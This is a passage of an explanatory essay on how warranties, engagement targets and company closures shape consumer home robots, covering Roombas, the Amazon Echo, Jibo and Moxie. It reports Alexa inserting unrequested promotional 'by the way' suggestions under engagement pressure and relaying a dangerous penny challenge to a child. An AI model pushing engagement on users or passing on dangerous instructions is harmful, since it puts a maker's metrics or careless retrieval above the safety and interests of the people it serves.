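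A warranty gives a maker a direct reason to prevent early failures. Suppose a company sells 100,000 vacuums with a one-year warranty, and each failure in that year costs it $100 to fix. If 6% fail, it pays $600,000, or $6 per robot. A better motor that cuts the failure rate to 4% saves $2 per robot, so it's worth fitting if it adds less than $2 to the cost. If the motor only postpones failures from month 14 to month 30, it saves the company nothing under the warranty. The incentive to prevent failures after the first year has to come from the company's reputation, but reviews written in a robot's first month can't cover those failures.

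It is hard to say how reliable Roombas have been under this regime. They held about 42% of the US market and 65% of the Japanese market in 2024, which is some evidence that they work, but brand and price also affect market share. In June 2024 the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles consumer complaints, analysed those against iRobot. Its findings included warranty and repair problems and trouble with refunds. iRobot replied that it had a "robust quality operation". A failure rate can't be worked out from complaints, because satisfied owners don't file them.

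### Reading the warranty

Early Roombas came with short warranties. The *Limited Warranty* in an old iRobot customer booklet lasted ninety days. Another version, undated and hosted by the shopping channel QVC, covered the robot for a year but the battery for only six months.

iRobot's current US warranty lasts one year from purchase or delivery and covers defects in materials and workmanship. If the robot fails, iRobot chooses whether to repair it or replace it, possibly with a reconditioned machine. It promises to do so within a "commercially reasonable time", with no number of days attached. A repaired part has cover for the rest of the year or for ninety days, whichever is longer. The owner needs proof of purchase from an authorised seller, and may have to pay a handling fee if iRobot decides that the warranty doesn't apply.

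iRobot's warranty doesn't cover problems caused by normal wear, accidents, misuse or unauthorised cleaning solutions. It also excludes defects related to weak home Wi-Fi or internet outages, which matters for a robot that many people control by phone. Filters, brushes and bags aren't covered.

iRobot disclaims liability for "loss of use of Products or functionality" as far as the law allows, whereas a warehouse with an uptime clause in its SLA receives money for that loss. iRobot also limits its liability to the purchase price, except in cases of gross negligence, intentional misconduct, or death or injury caused by its proven negligence. How courts treat such limits is a matter of product liability law.

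iRobot sells warranty extensions of one or three years, and Wong described the company's warranty and other services as a way to build customers' "confidence in the Robot Products' reliability". The extensions give iRobot a stake in how well the robot holds up in later years. They may also make owners less careful, as full protection apparently did with hospital scanners, although ordinary use is usually enough to wear out a vacuum.

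### The law underneath

In the United States, makers can choose whether to give a written warranty. If they do, the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 requires them to state the terms plainly and label the warranty "full" or "limited". Under a full warranty, the maker must offer a refund or a free replacement if it can't fix the product after a reasonable number of attempts. A limited warranty, such as iRobot's, doesn't have to include that remedy.

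The act also protects implied warranties, the basic promises that state law adds to a sale, chiefly that the product is fit for its ordinary purpose. A maker that gives a written warranty can't disclaim them, though if the warranty is limited, the maker may restrict them to the same period. iRobot's warranty replaces implied warranties "where permitted by applicable law", but Magnuson-Moss permits little of that during the first year. Few consumers could afford to sue over a $400 vacuum if those who win couldn't usually recover their legal fees.

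European buyers have stronger minimum legal protection. Under the EU's 2019 Sale of Goods Directive, the seller is liable for at least two years for defects that existed at delivery, and the law presumes that any defect appearing in the first year existed then. iRobot's own warranty for Britain and much of Europe also lasts two years, in addition to these rights.

| | iRobot's US warranty | iRobot's European warranty | EU legal guarantee |
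|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | iRobot | iRobot | The seller |
| Length | 1 year | 2 years | At least 2 years |
| Battery | Covered, except for normal wear | Not covered | Covered if defective at delivery |
| Remedy | Repair or replacement, as iRobot chooses | Repair or replacement, as iRobot chooses | Repair or replacement, usually as the buyer chooses; money back if that fails |

The EU has since added a directive on repair, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026. EUbusiness' *EU Directive on repair of goods* (2026) explains that makers of the products listed in the directive's Annex II must repair them for a reasonable price and within a reasonable time, even after the guarantee has ended. They also can't use software or contract terms to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason.

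Robot vacuums appear to fall outside that duty. Annex II, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lists vacuum cleaners, but it refers to a 2013 ecodesign regulation that expressly excludes robot and battery-powered models. A revised ecodesign regulation could bring them in. Another part of the directive already covers Roombas because it applies to consumer goods generally. Under it, a buyer who chooses repair over replacement under the legal guarantee gets an extra year of coverage. If a robot breaks in month 20 and the seller repairs it, the guarantee runs to month 36 instead of month 24. In the earlier calculation, that would give someone other than the owner a reason to care about failures in month 30.

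### Pictures from inside the house

None of these rules did much to protect the people in the best-known privacy failure involving a robot vacuum. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) summarises how development versions of the Roomba J7 photographed the insides of homes in 2020, including a woman on the toilet and a young child. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, which hires people to label pictures so that software can learn to recognise objects. Workers in Venezuela then shared some of the images in online groups.

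The magazine that broke the story in December 2022 obtained 15 of the images. HotHardware reported that iRobot had sent Scale AI more than two million. The known leak is therefore a tiny fraction of what strangers could have shared. iRobot replied that the robots were specially modified, and that the people in the pictures were employees and paid testers who had signed consent agreements. The company said no customer's data had leaked.

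For *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), MIT Technology Review followed up with nearly a dozen testers. Their agreements let iRobot use their images for machine learning but did not explicitly disclose that other people would look at them. iRobot said that separate terms covered the tests in which it collected images for labelling. One tester, who worked in IT, thought the company had disclosed the collection responsibly but objected that a contractor could export the images. Testers reported receiving $30 to $120 in gift cards for weeks of data.

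There is no sign that the robots cleaned badly. The testers hadn't bought them, so no consumer warranty applied, and even a paying customer would have struggled to call the leak a defect in materials or workmanship. If any promise was broken, it was the one in iRobot's test agreement that outside companies would be vetted and bound to strict confidentiality. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI only after reporters asked about the photos. The tester from IT concluded that "only hard economic incentives will make companies focus on this", which the multitask model would support.

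Other makers have had security failures in robots that people had bought. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in 2024 that strangers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities that May and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. In February 2026 The Verge reported that an owner who wanted to steer a new DJI vacuum with a game controller had gained access to thousands of other people's machines. Neither problem involved suction or battery life. Under a warranty worded like iRobot's, an owner might argue that a security hole is a defect in workmanship, but a successful claim would bring only a repaired or replacement vacuum.

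European law goes somewhat further. The Sale of Goods Directive requires sellers to ensure that buyers of connected products get security updates for as long as they can reasonably expect them. That gives an owner a claim to have the security hole fixed, though a fix doesn't undo anything a stranger has already seen.

Consumer pressure can't fill the gap unless owners find out, and most of the people in iRobot's two million images have no way of knowing who has viewed those images. iRobot said it had notified the people in the 15 leaked images, but the testers who contacted the magazine had heard nothing.

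### Did low prices punish the careful maker?

iRobot's revenue peaked in 2021 at nearly $1.6 billion, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘It’s a cage match’*, and had fallen by more than half by 2024. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy the company for $1.7 billion, but the two gave up in January 2024 after objections from European and American competition authorities. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy.

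The evidence only partly supports reading this as the story of a careful company that lost to cheap and careless rivals. iRobot did have the better reputation on privacy. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, a privacy review from the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, called its vacuums "the good guys" and noted that Consumer Reports had rated them the most private and secure it reviewed in 2021. A security firm that Mozilla hired in 2022 found no problems in the Roomba i3. But the pictures leaked through contractors, which no test of a finished robot would catch. A good privacy record also doesn't show whether iRobot's machines were safer or more durable.

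The evidence that iRobot lost its market because it was careful is even weaker. In the declaration, Wong blames competition, price cuts, inflation, high interest rates, the failed Amazon deal and new tariffs that would add more than $23 million to costs in 2025, but doesn't mention spending on safety or privacy. The omission proves little, since a finance chief explaining a bankruptcy has little reason to itemise such costs, but the claim needs some positive evidence and the declaration contains none.

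Rivals also seem to have beaten iRobot on features. The company spent heavily to add laser navigation, and Colin Angle, its co-founder and former chief executive, conceded that its wet-mopping feature had lagged behind competitors'. He blamed the company's decline mostly on Chinese companies with a protected home market and on the regulators who stopped the Amazon deal, but he had reasons to prefer outside causes because he was in charge for most of the decline.

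Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that made most of iRobot's vacuums, also reports partnerships with the competing brands Shark and Anker. Brands can give the same factory very different designs and testing budgets, but it seems unlikely that these companies were competing on how carefully their vacuums were manufactured.

Price competition hurt iRobot, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it did so because iRobot took more care. The leak didn't start the decline either, since revenue was already falling when the story broke. iRobot cut its workforce by about 40% in its 2024 restructuring and moved some engineering to cheaper countries. A more modest concern is that a company in that position has less to spend on anything its customers can't see, whether or not it was careful before. Wong didn't break the cuts down in enough detail to show whether safety or privacy work suffered.

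### A guarantee from a bankrupt company

By the autumn of 2025 iRobot was running out of cash. Its last potential buyer withdrew in October, and iRobot stopped making scheduled payments to Picea, its manufacturer. The following month Picea also became its lender by buying iRobot's main loan, which had about $190 million outstanding. On 14 December iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan that transferred full ownership to Picea and left iRobot's shareholders with nothing.

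iRobot (2025) told owners that it anticipated no disruption to the app, customer programmes or product support. It couldn't simply carry on as before, though. A company in bankruptcy generally needs the court's permission to meet obligations from before the filing, and iRobot had to ask for leave to keep honouring its customer programmes, including the warranty.

The bankruptcy ended about as well as owners could have hoped, since they still have a company to bring warranty claims to. According to Stretto, the firm that handled notices for the case, the court approved the plan on 22 January 2026, it took effect the next day, and the case closed in February. By July the company had made its first American launch since the bankruptcy, which Davis (2026) described in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*. In September iRobot (2026) unveiled the Roomba Duo, its first vacuum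 with two units. These new products don't prove that the company paid every old warranty claim.

iRobot (2026) announced a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to take charge of US customers' data and protect it from the non-American side of the business. The subsidiary was to have a board of US citizens and its own data security officer. It is not yet clear how well the separation works. Roomba's warranty gave owners no say in which company would eventually hold the map of their home.

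Wong wrote that winding iRobot down had been "a real possibility" in the autumn. If that had happened, an American with a broken six-month-old Roomba would have become an unsecured creditor, behind a lender with first claim on nearly all of the company's property. A European who had bought from a shop could still have turned to the shop, because the European legal guarantee binds the seller. Europeans who buy directly from a maker that fails don't have this advantage.

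The value of a guarantee therefore depends on whether the company behind it stays solvent. If an extended warranty would pay out $100 on average, but there's a one-in-five chance that the maker closes before paying anything, the warranty is worth $80. The risk of closure also makes a warranty a weaker signal of quality, since a company that expects to run out of money before the claims arrive can promise ten years of coverage as cheaply as one.

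The Roomba's simplicity also protected its owners. Liebergall (2025) noted in *Roomba bites the dust* that even if Picea had broken iRobot up for parts, the vacuums should have kept cleaning without the app or a cloud connection. Neato, a rival, had closed, and its customers had already lost their vacuums' smart functions by the time 9to5Mac covered the iRobot filing.

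## Amazon Echo: a home device valued by what its owners do later

iRobot had to cover its costs mainly by selling vacuums. Amazon didn't expect to do that with the Echo, the smart speaker it launched in 2014. An Echo sits on a shelf or kitchen counter and listens for requests to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which answers questions, plays music and controls lights. Amazon generally sold it at or below the cost of making it. In 2019 Dave Limp, then the head of devices, explained that "we make money when people actually use the device".

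Amazon put the Echo in a very large number of homes and for years managed it by an objective close to the engagement bonus in the kitchen-robot example. The Echo has no arm or wheels, so it can't collide with anyone, but its history is some of the best evidence available on how such an objective affects a household product.

### Crediting a speaker with later spending

Amazon valued products internally by "downstream impact", an estimate of a product's worth based on how much its buyers go on to spend with Amazon. The fullest public account is Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024. A team of economists, one of whom later won a Nobel Prize, developed the measure in 2011. It made sense for the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader, because Kindle buyers are very likely to buy ebooks, but that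 revenue goes to the books business, so the Kindle's own accounts understate its value.

The link between a speaker and later spending is looser. Suppose a company loses $20 on each speaker it sells and spends another $30 running the voice service over the next three years. Suppose also that speaker owners spend $400 a year more with the company than other customers do. If the company keeps 10 cents of each dollar as profit, it earns an extra $40 a year from each owner, or $120 over three years. If it credits all of that profit to the speaker, it records a gain of $70 per speaker.

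But keen customers are also the most likely to buy the speaker. If they would have spent $300 of the extra $400 anyway, the speaker brought in only $10 a year, or $30 in total, and the company lost $20 on it. The Rolls-Royce study had the same problem because airlines that chose hourly contracts differed from those that didn't.

Amazon's researchers know about this problem. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects of hundreds of customer actions across hundreds of millions of customers. The method uses a customer's history to predict how likely they are to take an action and how much they will spend, then looks for a link between the errors in the two predictions. It can correct only for differences recorded in the data. Another Amazon paper, *Valuing an Engagement Surface using a Large Scale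 Dynamic Causal Model* (2024), accounts for other things that customers do at the same time.

The devices team seems to have been less careful. People who spoke to the Journal said it would claim the top of the range of estimates when it pitched to senior management. Former executives also said divisions could count the same revenue more than once. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV streaming stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's paid membership programme, both teams could claim part of the membership revenue.

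Suppose a family buys both devices, the company loses $40 on each, and the family's new membership brings in $60 of profit. If each team claims $45 of that profit, each device appears to make $5, although the company has lost $20 overall.

| | Loss on devices | Credit from the membership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker team | $40 | $45 | $5 gain |
| Streaming team | $40 | $45 | $5 gain |
| Whole company | $80 | $60 | $20 loss |

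Both teams can report success and ask for more staff, though the company is worse off. Even the bottom row is a generous estimate, because it assumes the family wouldn't have joined without the devices.

### Billions lost on a "smart timer"

Amazon's devices division, which at one point had over 15,000 employees, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents the Journal obtained. The figure includes Kindles and Ring doorbells, and the Echo's share isn't public. Since the Kindle and Ring made money, the other products together must have lost more than $25 billion. A former Echo employee called downstream impact "the golden thing that kept us all afloat".

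Amazon had hoped that people would shop by talking to the speaker, but they mostly used it for simple free functions. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former senior employee said. Internal documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2021 showed that most owners used voice commands only to play music, set a timer and turn on lights, Tech Monitor reported.

Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021) covers the same documents along with Amazon's objections. In some years, only 85% of new users were still talking to Alexa after a week. Amazon replied that the vast majority of customers who registered a device were active a month later and beyond. According to another memo, new users had discovered, within three hours, half the features they would ever use. Amazon dismissed that figure as dating from 2016.

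*Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* (Carpenter, 2022) cites a 2020 survey in which 2% of respondents regularly used voice shopping tools and 63% had no interest in them. Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used it to shop, but declined to say how often or how much they bought. Both figures can be true, because Amazon's includes anyone who has shopped with an Echo even once.

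Alexa's revenue did not keep pace with its use. Customers' interactions with Alexa grew by 30% in the year before Thurrott reported on the division's losses in 2022, when it was losing about $5 billion a year. A maker that based staff bonuses on interactions would have rewarded that growth despite the losses. Downstream impact was an attempt to measure something more valuable than use, but it relied on a guess about what the use would lead to.

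Amazon rejected the idea that its devices business had failed. It told GeekWire that it judged its businesses in several ways, including by how they help each other grow, and that the devices division had established numerous profitable businesses. It also said that hundreds of millions of its devices were in use, and that "there is no greater measure of success".

In *Amazon Devices Did Not Fail Due to DSI*, a reply to the Journal, an analyst blames the losses on a bet that voice would become a major computing platform, and on a sales strategy that didn't adapt. Some evidence supports this. A former devices executive told the Journal that new products didn't need a timetable for making a profit, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, was enthusiastic about Alexa. The bet probably explains why Amazon built the Echo so ambitiously, but it doesn't explain why the losses went largely unchallenged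 inside the company for so long. A generous estimate of owners' later spending was probably part of the reason.

### "By the way"

A company that earns money only from what owners do after buying a device has a reason to prompt them. Voicebot reported that by 2021 Amazon was suggesting things to try when people spoke to Alexa and was testing audio advertising. In February of that year, Higginbotham (2021) wrote in *Alexa, stop spamming me. Hey Google, you too* that the speakers had begun to follow their answers with unrelated information, introduced by "by the way" or "as a side note". This happened three or four times in a few days. MediaPost quoted a Reddit user who had asked for an alarm and was offered a different way to wake up.

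Alexa's suggestions advertised "another feature or service", according to Tom's Guide's *did you know Alexa's annoying suggestions can be turned off?*, and users could turn them off with a spoken command. They did little for Amazon in the household of one journalist, Del Rey (2024), who wrote in *Would a gen AI-powered Alexa return real profits for Amazon?* that Alexa "started to sound more desperate" over time. Del Rey recalled that the family had loved using the Echo for dance parties after meals, but bought no more from Amazon than before and slowly used the speaker less.

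No published account describes a manager ordering suggestions to raise downstream impact. Google's speaker was making similar remarks in the same weeks, so Amazon's accounting can't be the whole explanation. The suggestions also have an innocent reason, since a speaker without a screen has no menu, and an owner who found half of its useful features on the first afternoon may never hear about the rest. Still, a company that only wanted to help could have offered a tour on request.

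The Journal reported that Amazon limited advertisements on the speakers because they bothered users. Consumer pressure works on an annoyance this common, as it would on a robot arm that jams. The harm was also small, at a few wasted seconds each time. A mobile robot that made similar suggestions might have to approach someone first, which would add to exposure.

### The penny challenge

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked her family's Echo for a challenge. Alexa suggested one from the web, which was to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Fire officials had already warned that this stunt, which had spread on TikTok, could start fires and that people could lose fingers or die. Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl* reports that the girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, heard the answer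 and shouted, "No, Alexa, no!" Livdahl told the BBC that her daughter was too smart to try it anyway. Amazon called the answer an error and said it had acted quickly to fix it.

The cause looks like an ordinary defect. Alexa had reportedly taken its answer from an article warning readers about such challenges (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child*, 2021). The software picked out the instructions and left out the warning. The girl had asked for a challenge, so this wasn't one of Amazon's unrequested suggestions. A company with an uptime guarantee could have made the same mistake with the same search software.

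The error may still have a weaker connection to Amazon's objective. A company that wants people to ask its speaker about everything has a reason to let it answer from the open web, while a more cautious company might limit it to material its staff had checked. That could help explain why the Echo was exposed to this sort of error, but there is no evidence that anyone at Amazon knew about the danger and accepted it to increase use. The quick correction also followed a public complaint and international press coverage, which most faults in home devices never get.

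### Children's recordings

The clearest case against Amazon concerns privacy. In 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, and the Justice Department accused the company of breaking the rules on children's data. When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon saves the recording and makes a written transcript. According to the government's complaint, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and even then failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. The government also accused it of keeping location data that users had asked it to delete, and of repeatedly failing to fix the problem after discovering it.

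More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and accept a court order. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* explains that the company must delete children's profiles after 18 months without use, unless a parent wants to keep them. The case settled without a trial, so the accusations remain unproven.

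Amazon's indefinite storage of the recordings was almost certainly deliberate, since the complaint records the company's own reasons for it, which were to respond to commands, let parents review the recordings and improve speech recognition. Children's speech differs from adults', so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children. The failures to delete are harder to judge. When data is copied into many databases, an engineer can easily miss one, which would be an ordinary defect. But leaving a known failure in place fits the multitask model, in which work that earns nothing gets neglected, though the published allegations don't establish why the repairs failed.

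The pursuit of data was probably a cause here, but it's less clear that the pursuit of use was. A speaker that can't understand a six-year-old doesn't work well, so a maker that guaranteed accurate speech recognition would have had at least as good a reason to keep the recordings. An SLA wouldn't have protected these children, and it might have given the company another excuse.

Amazon also used people to improve the software. Fortune (2019) reported that a team of thousands listened to Alexa recordings and transcribed them, much as Scale AI's workers labelled iRobot's photographs. Toni Reid, who was in charge of the Echo, had told Fortune (2018) that Amazon used the data only to improve its speech technology. But *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than a dozen former employees, reported that the company mostly saw Alexa as a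 way to keep customers engaged with Amazon and to gather data for targeting advertisements. The two accounts are six years apart, so Amazon's aims may have changed.

The $25 million penalty works out at about $31 for each child's profile. It equals about a day and a half of the devices division's losses in 2019, when the division lost more than $6 billion. The court order probably matters more, because it forbids Amazon to create or improve any data product using recordings that a parent has asked it to delete. This removes one of the benefits of keeping them.

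### A new boss and a new Alexa

Andy Jassy became Amazon's chief executive in 2021 and soon reviewed the profitability of its businesses. He often asked managers to show how a product would make money without counting downstream impact, people familiar with the discussions told the Journal. Glow, a video-calling device, was one of the products that failed this test. Amazon cancelled it in October 2022, a year after its launch. Amazon also spent more than $1 billion developing Astro, a home robot that it sold by invitation only for $1,600. It ended the business version of Astro in July 2024.

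Amazon made these changes because of its losses, without any law requiring them, which is good evidence that a company can abandon a poor objective by itself. But it took years, and few makers of home robots could lose $25 billion while they learned. Amazon also didn't drop the measure entirely. A spokeswoman said the company would keep judging businesses partly by how they helped the rest of the company grow.

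Jassy also wanted Alexa to earn money directly, and a group inside Amazon worked on a paid version built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Limp had demonstrated a conversational Alexa in September 2023, but it didn't reach the public for many months. One former employee told Goldman that it "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria" for release. Language models can make things up and sometimes produce toxic content, and this one still had to carry out the old commands. Amazon said the former employees' information was dated.

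The delay counts in Amazon's favour, because the company held the product back even though it was badly behind its rivals and had promised nobody a level of performance. Hundreds of millions of people already relied on Alexa for timers and lights, and a clever assistant that sometimes failed to turn off the bedroom lamp would have annoyed them. Their habits gave Amazon a reason to protect reliability even without an SLA. But there was also pressure to release the product. A member of the team told the Journal in 2024 that the technology wasn't ready "but they have a deadline".

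The new assistant, Alexa+, is now widely available, mostly bundled with other products and services. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) reported that in October 2026 it was free for all Prime members on Echo devices, tablets, the web and a phone app. Every Fire TV device in the United States has it at no charge, with or without Prime. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the volume of conversation there had nearly doubled. Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan on 29 October with a free trial period, after which it will cost ¥3,000 a month, or nothing extra for Prime members, according to *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (ケータイ Watch, 2026).

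At the Japanese launch of Alexa+, Amazon still cited figures for dependable, basic uses. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) reports that customers in Japan had played more than 520 million hours of music through Echo devices in a year and used Alexa to operate smart-home equipment more than 2.6 billion times. The demonstration then moved on to shopping, with the presenter asking what to take on a mountain hike, requesting rainwear recommendations and having Alexa add a jacket to the shopping cart.

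If Alexa+ comes free with Prime, most of its value to Amazon has to come from memberships kept and goods sold, and someone again has to estimate how much of that it caused. In October 2026, Jassy told analysts that American customers who used Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, spent 50% more per order than those who didn't. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that more than 400 million customers had used it in a year. But people may be more likely to consult an assistant when they are buying a washing machine than when they are buying soap, which could explain the 50% difference even if the assistant never persuaded anyone to spend more.

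## Jibo and Moxie: companion robots whose makers closed

Amazon kept Alexa running for years while its devices division lost billions. Jibo, Inc. and Embodied, two American start-ups that sold companion robots, had no rich parent company to cover their losses, and both closed. Their robots relied on remote servers. Without those servers, the Jibo robot lost much of what it could do, and Moxie, Embodied's robot, would have been unable to do anything useful. When iRobot went bankrupt, its vacuums could still have cleaned without servers.

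### Jibo's farewell

Jibo was a tabletop robot that recognised the people in a household, turned its head to greet them and told jokes. Its maker wanted it to be "the world's first family robot", Courteville Group said, and raised nearly $3.7 million for it on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo in 2014. Venture capital firms put in another $73 million, according to The Robot Report. After long delays, backers received their robots in September 2017. The list price was $899, and *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* noted that Amazon's Echo was by then on sale for nearly $700 less.

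The Echo could answer questions too, so Jibo had to compete on charm. It shifted its weight between sentences and purred when someone petted its head. The Verge Today reported that its designers made every aspect of it as lovable as they could, and one owner said that "his winning trait is his personality". The designers plainly wanted owners to become attached to Jibo. Unlike Amazon's, Jibo's internal targets haven't become public, so it's unclear whether its managers tracked daily use, sales or something else.

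In November 2018 the company withdrew its business registration and sold its technology to SQN Venture Partners, an investment firm. SQN kept the servers running for a while, but the updates stopped and the servers began to malfunction, according to Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*. The last email its author could find from the Jibo team was sent the previous July and advertised a discount.

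In March 2019, Jibo owners found that their robots had a farewell speech, which said the servers would be turned off "soon" and thanked the family "for having me around". It gave no date and offered no refund. Jibo would keep some functions, but Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye* guessed that it would lose others, including its ability to answer simple questions. The Verge reported in July 2020 that Jibo was getting a second life, but that doesn't seem to have helped ordinary buyers much. When Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) were choosing robots to study for *Promises, Promises*, they found that people could still buy a Jibo, even though its manufacturer had made it obsolete.

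### Moxie's last weeks

Embodied launched Moxie in 2020 for children aged about six to nine, and later widened the range to ages five to ten. Moxie is about a foot tall, with a soft blue body and large green eyes. Embodied promised that it would promote "social, emotional, and cognitive development" through play, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported at the launch. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* says Moxie was made specifically with autistic children in mind. Psychotherapy Networker gave its price as $1,499, but by the time Embodied closed, it sold for $799.

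Embodied's internal targets aren't public either. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moxie robots had held more than 4 million conversations since 2020 and reached tens of thousands of American families. If that meant 40,000 families, they averaged about 100 conversations each in four years. A few children could have talked to Moxie every day while many gave up within a month. Embodied also advertised the percentage of children whose social skills improved after playing with Moxie, which is a more relevant measure than use.

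Some owners relied heavily on Moxie and had a lot to lose if its servers shut down. Fortune (2022) quoted a message to Embodied from a 30-year-old with depression and no friends, who wrote that "Moxie keeps me going".

In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the robots would probably stop working within days. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told customers that they would not get refunds, but that if someone bought the company or its assets, it would try to prioritise people who had bought a Moxie in the past 30 days. Warranties and repairs would end, and families who had borrowed to buy the robot would have to discuss their payment plans with the lender. The notice also said that the terms of service let Embodied stop "at any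 time without prior notice", and described its warning as a courtesy.

The notice told owners that Moxie's cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". But that same month, AppleInsider reported, Embodied announced OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a home computer and takes over the servers' basic functions. *OpenMoxie Release*, the company's accompanying letter, told owners to install an update and set up the program before the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. It referred owners who needed help to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video, and gave no guarantee about security. Embodied's engineers found this partial substitute within weeks, while the company was closing, which suggests that it could have had one ready years earlier.

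A new company, Moxie Robots, Inc., has since acquired the rights to the robot. It accepts no liability under Embodied's terms, and it says it hasn't received the old customers' data, so a revived Moxie won't remember the child it used to talk to. That is good for the family's privacy, but the child may have valued those memories.

### How attachment raises the stakes

The harm a maker should expect to cause by closing is roughly

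expected harm = chance of closing × number of attached users × harm to each

A maker with an engagement target has a reason to increase the number of attached users and the strength of their attachment. Moxie began with a series of "missions" in which the child and the robot got to know each other. The company had good reason to design these missions carefully, since children who bond with a robot keep using it. But it gained nothing from planning how the relationship would end, because when a company closes and retention drops to zero, no employees are left whose bonuses depend on retention.

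Heavy use may even make a company close sooner. Suppose a maker keeps $100 from each sale after paying for parts and marketing, and running the servers costs $4 a month per robot. The $100 covers 25 months of service. If children talk to the robot twice as much and the server bill doubles, it covers only 12.5 months. A subscription would help, but with a flat fee, the children who talk the most would still cost the most to serve.

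A service-level agreement would have given Embodied a reason to prevent outages while it was in business. It wouldn't have helped customers after the company closed, because service credits are deducted from bills and a closed company doesn't send any.

Designers could plan for a companion's ending from the start. Pataranutaporn (2026) proposes software companions designed this way, including a cloud-shaped character with a built-in life cycle, so its user knows from the first day that it will end. These are design sketches, and nobody has shown that they reduce grief. It would also be hard to persuade a manager with a retention target to adopt them.

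### What people feel when a robot stops

Parents posted videos of their children sobbing over Moxie, some of which went viral. Adults grieved for Jibo as well. *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'*, an Associated Press story carried by WHYY, describes a mother whose Jibo interrupted her conference calls. She and her husband were thinking of moving it to an empty guest bedroom, but when she heard about the shutdown, "my heart broke," she said. She compared the robot to her husband's annoying dog, which she realised she had loved all along. Her usage figures probably would not have shown her attachment, so engagement data may miss some attachments.

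Viral videos can't show how common such reactions are, because parents are unlikely to film a child who shrugs and goes back to playing. The research so far doesn't establish this either. Yang and colleagues surveyed 72 American adults about who was to blame for the children's suffering. Participants first watched a four-minute compilation of clips that the researchers had chosen because they showed distressed children, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many children were upset. After watching the clips, participants most often blamed the company, but they also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue, and a substantial number were unsure.

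Yang and colleagues cite a study that gives better evidence that children grow attached. It followed 19 families with a reading robot for four years. Eighteen kept the robot even after the children had outgrown it, and families went on charging and displaying it. But these families still had their robots, so the study can't show how losing one affects a child.

In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) ran an experiment on a much smaller loss. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if following their work. Each student then pressed a button to turn the arm off. For one group, the arm's motors all cut out at once, as they do in most robots. For the other, the arm slowly folded in on itself first. Most students in the first group described the arm as having died, while most in the second said it had gone to sleep. The second group also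 rated the arm as more likeable and intelligent.

Students described the arm as dead even though it had no face or voice and they knew they were switching it off. That isn't the same as grieving for it, and students who have known a robot for two minutes are a poor stand-in for a six-year-old who has talked to one for a year. Still, if people see switching off an arm as death, a gentler ending for a talking robot is probably worth the small effort of designing one, even though it wouldn't bring back a friend.

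*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to the families, analysed Embodied's public messages and owners' reactions online. It found that, without a planned final stage for Moxie, the company had shifted the emotional and technical work to parents. Embodied sent a letter from the "Global Robotics Lab", part of Moxie's fictional world, to help parents explain the closure, but they still had to break the news, and many would also have needed help with OpenMoxie. None of these studies followed the children who lost Moxie, so it is not known how long their distress lasted.

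### True claims about a robot that stops working

Before Moxie's maker closed, Gunawan and colleagues bought one of the robots to check the company's advertising. They collected 174 claims from the packaging, manuals and product pages of four social robots (Moxie, Miko, Eilik and Vector). Of these, 109 described features and 20 promised benefits or made general statements of value. The researchers tested 64 claims that they could check in a laboratory and confirmed 63.

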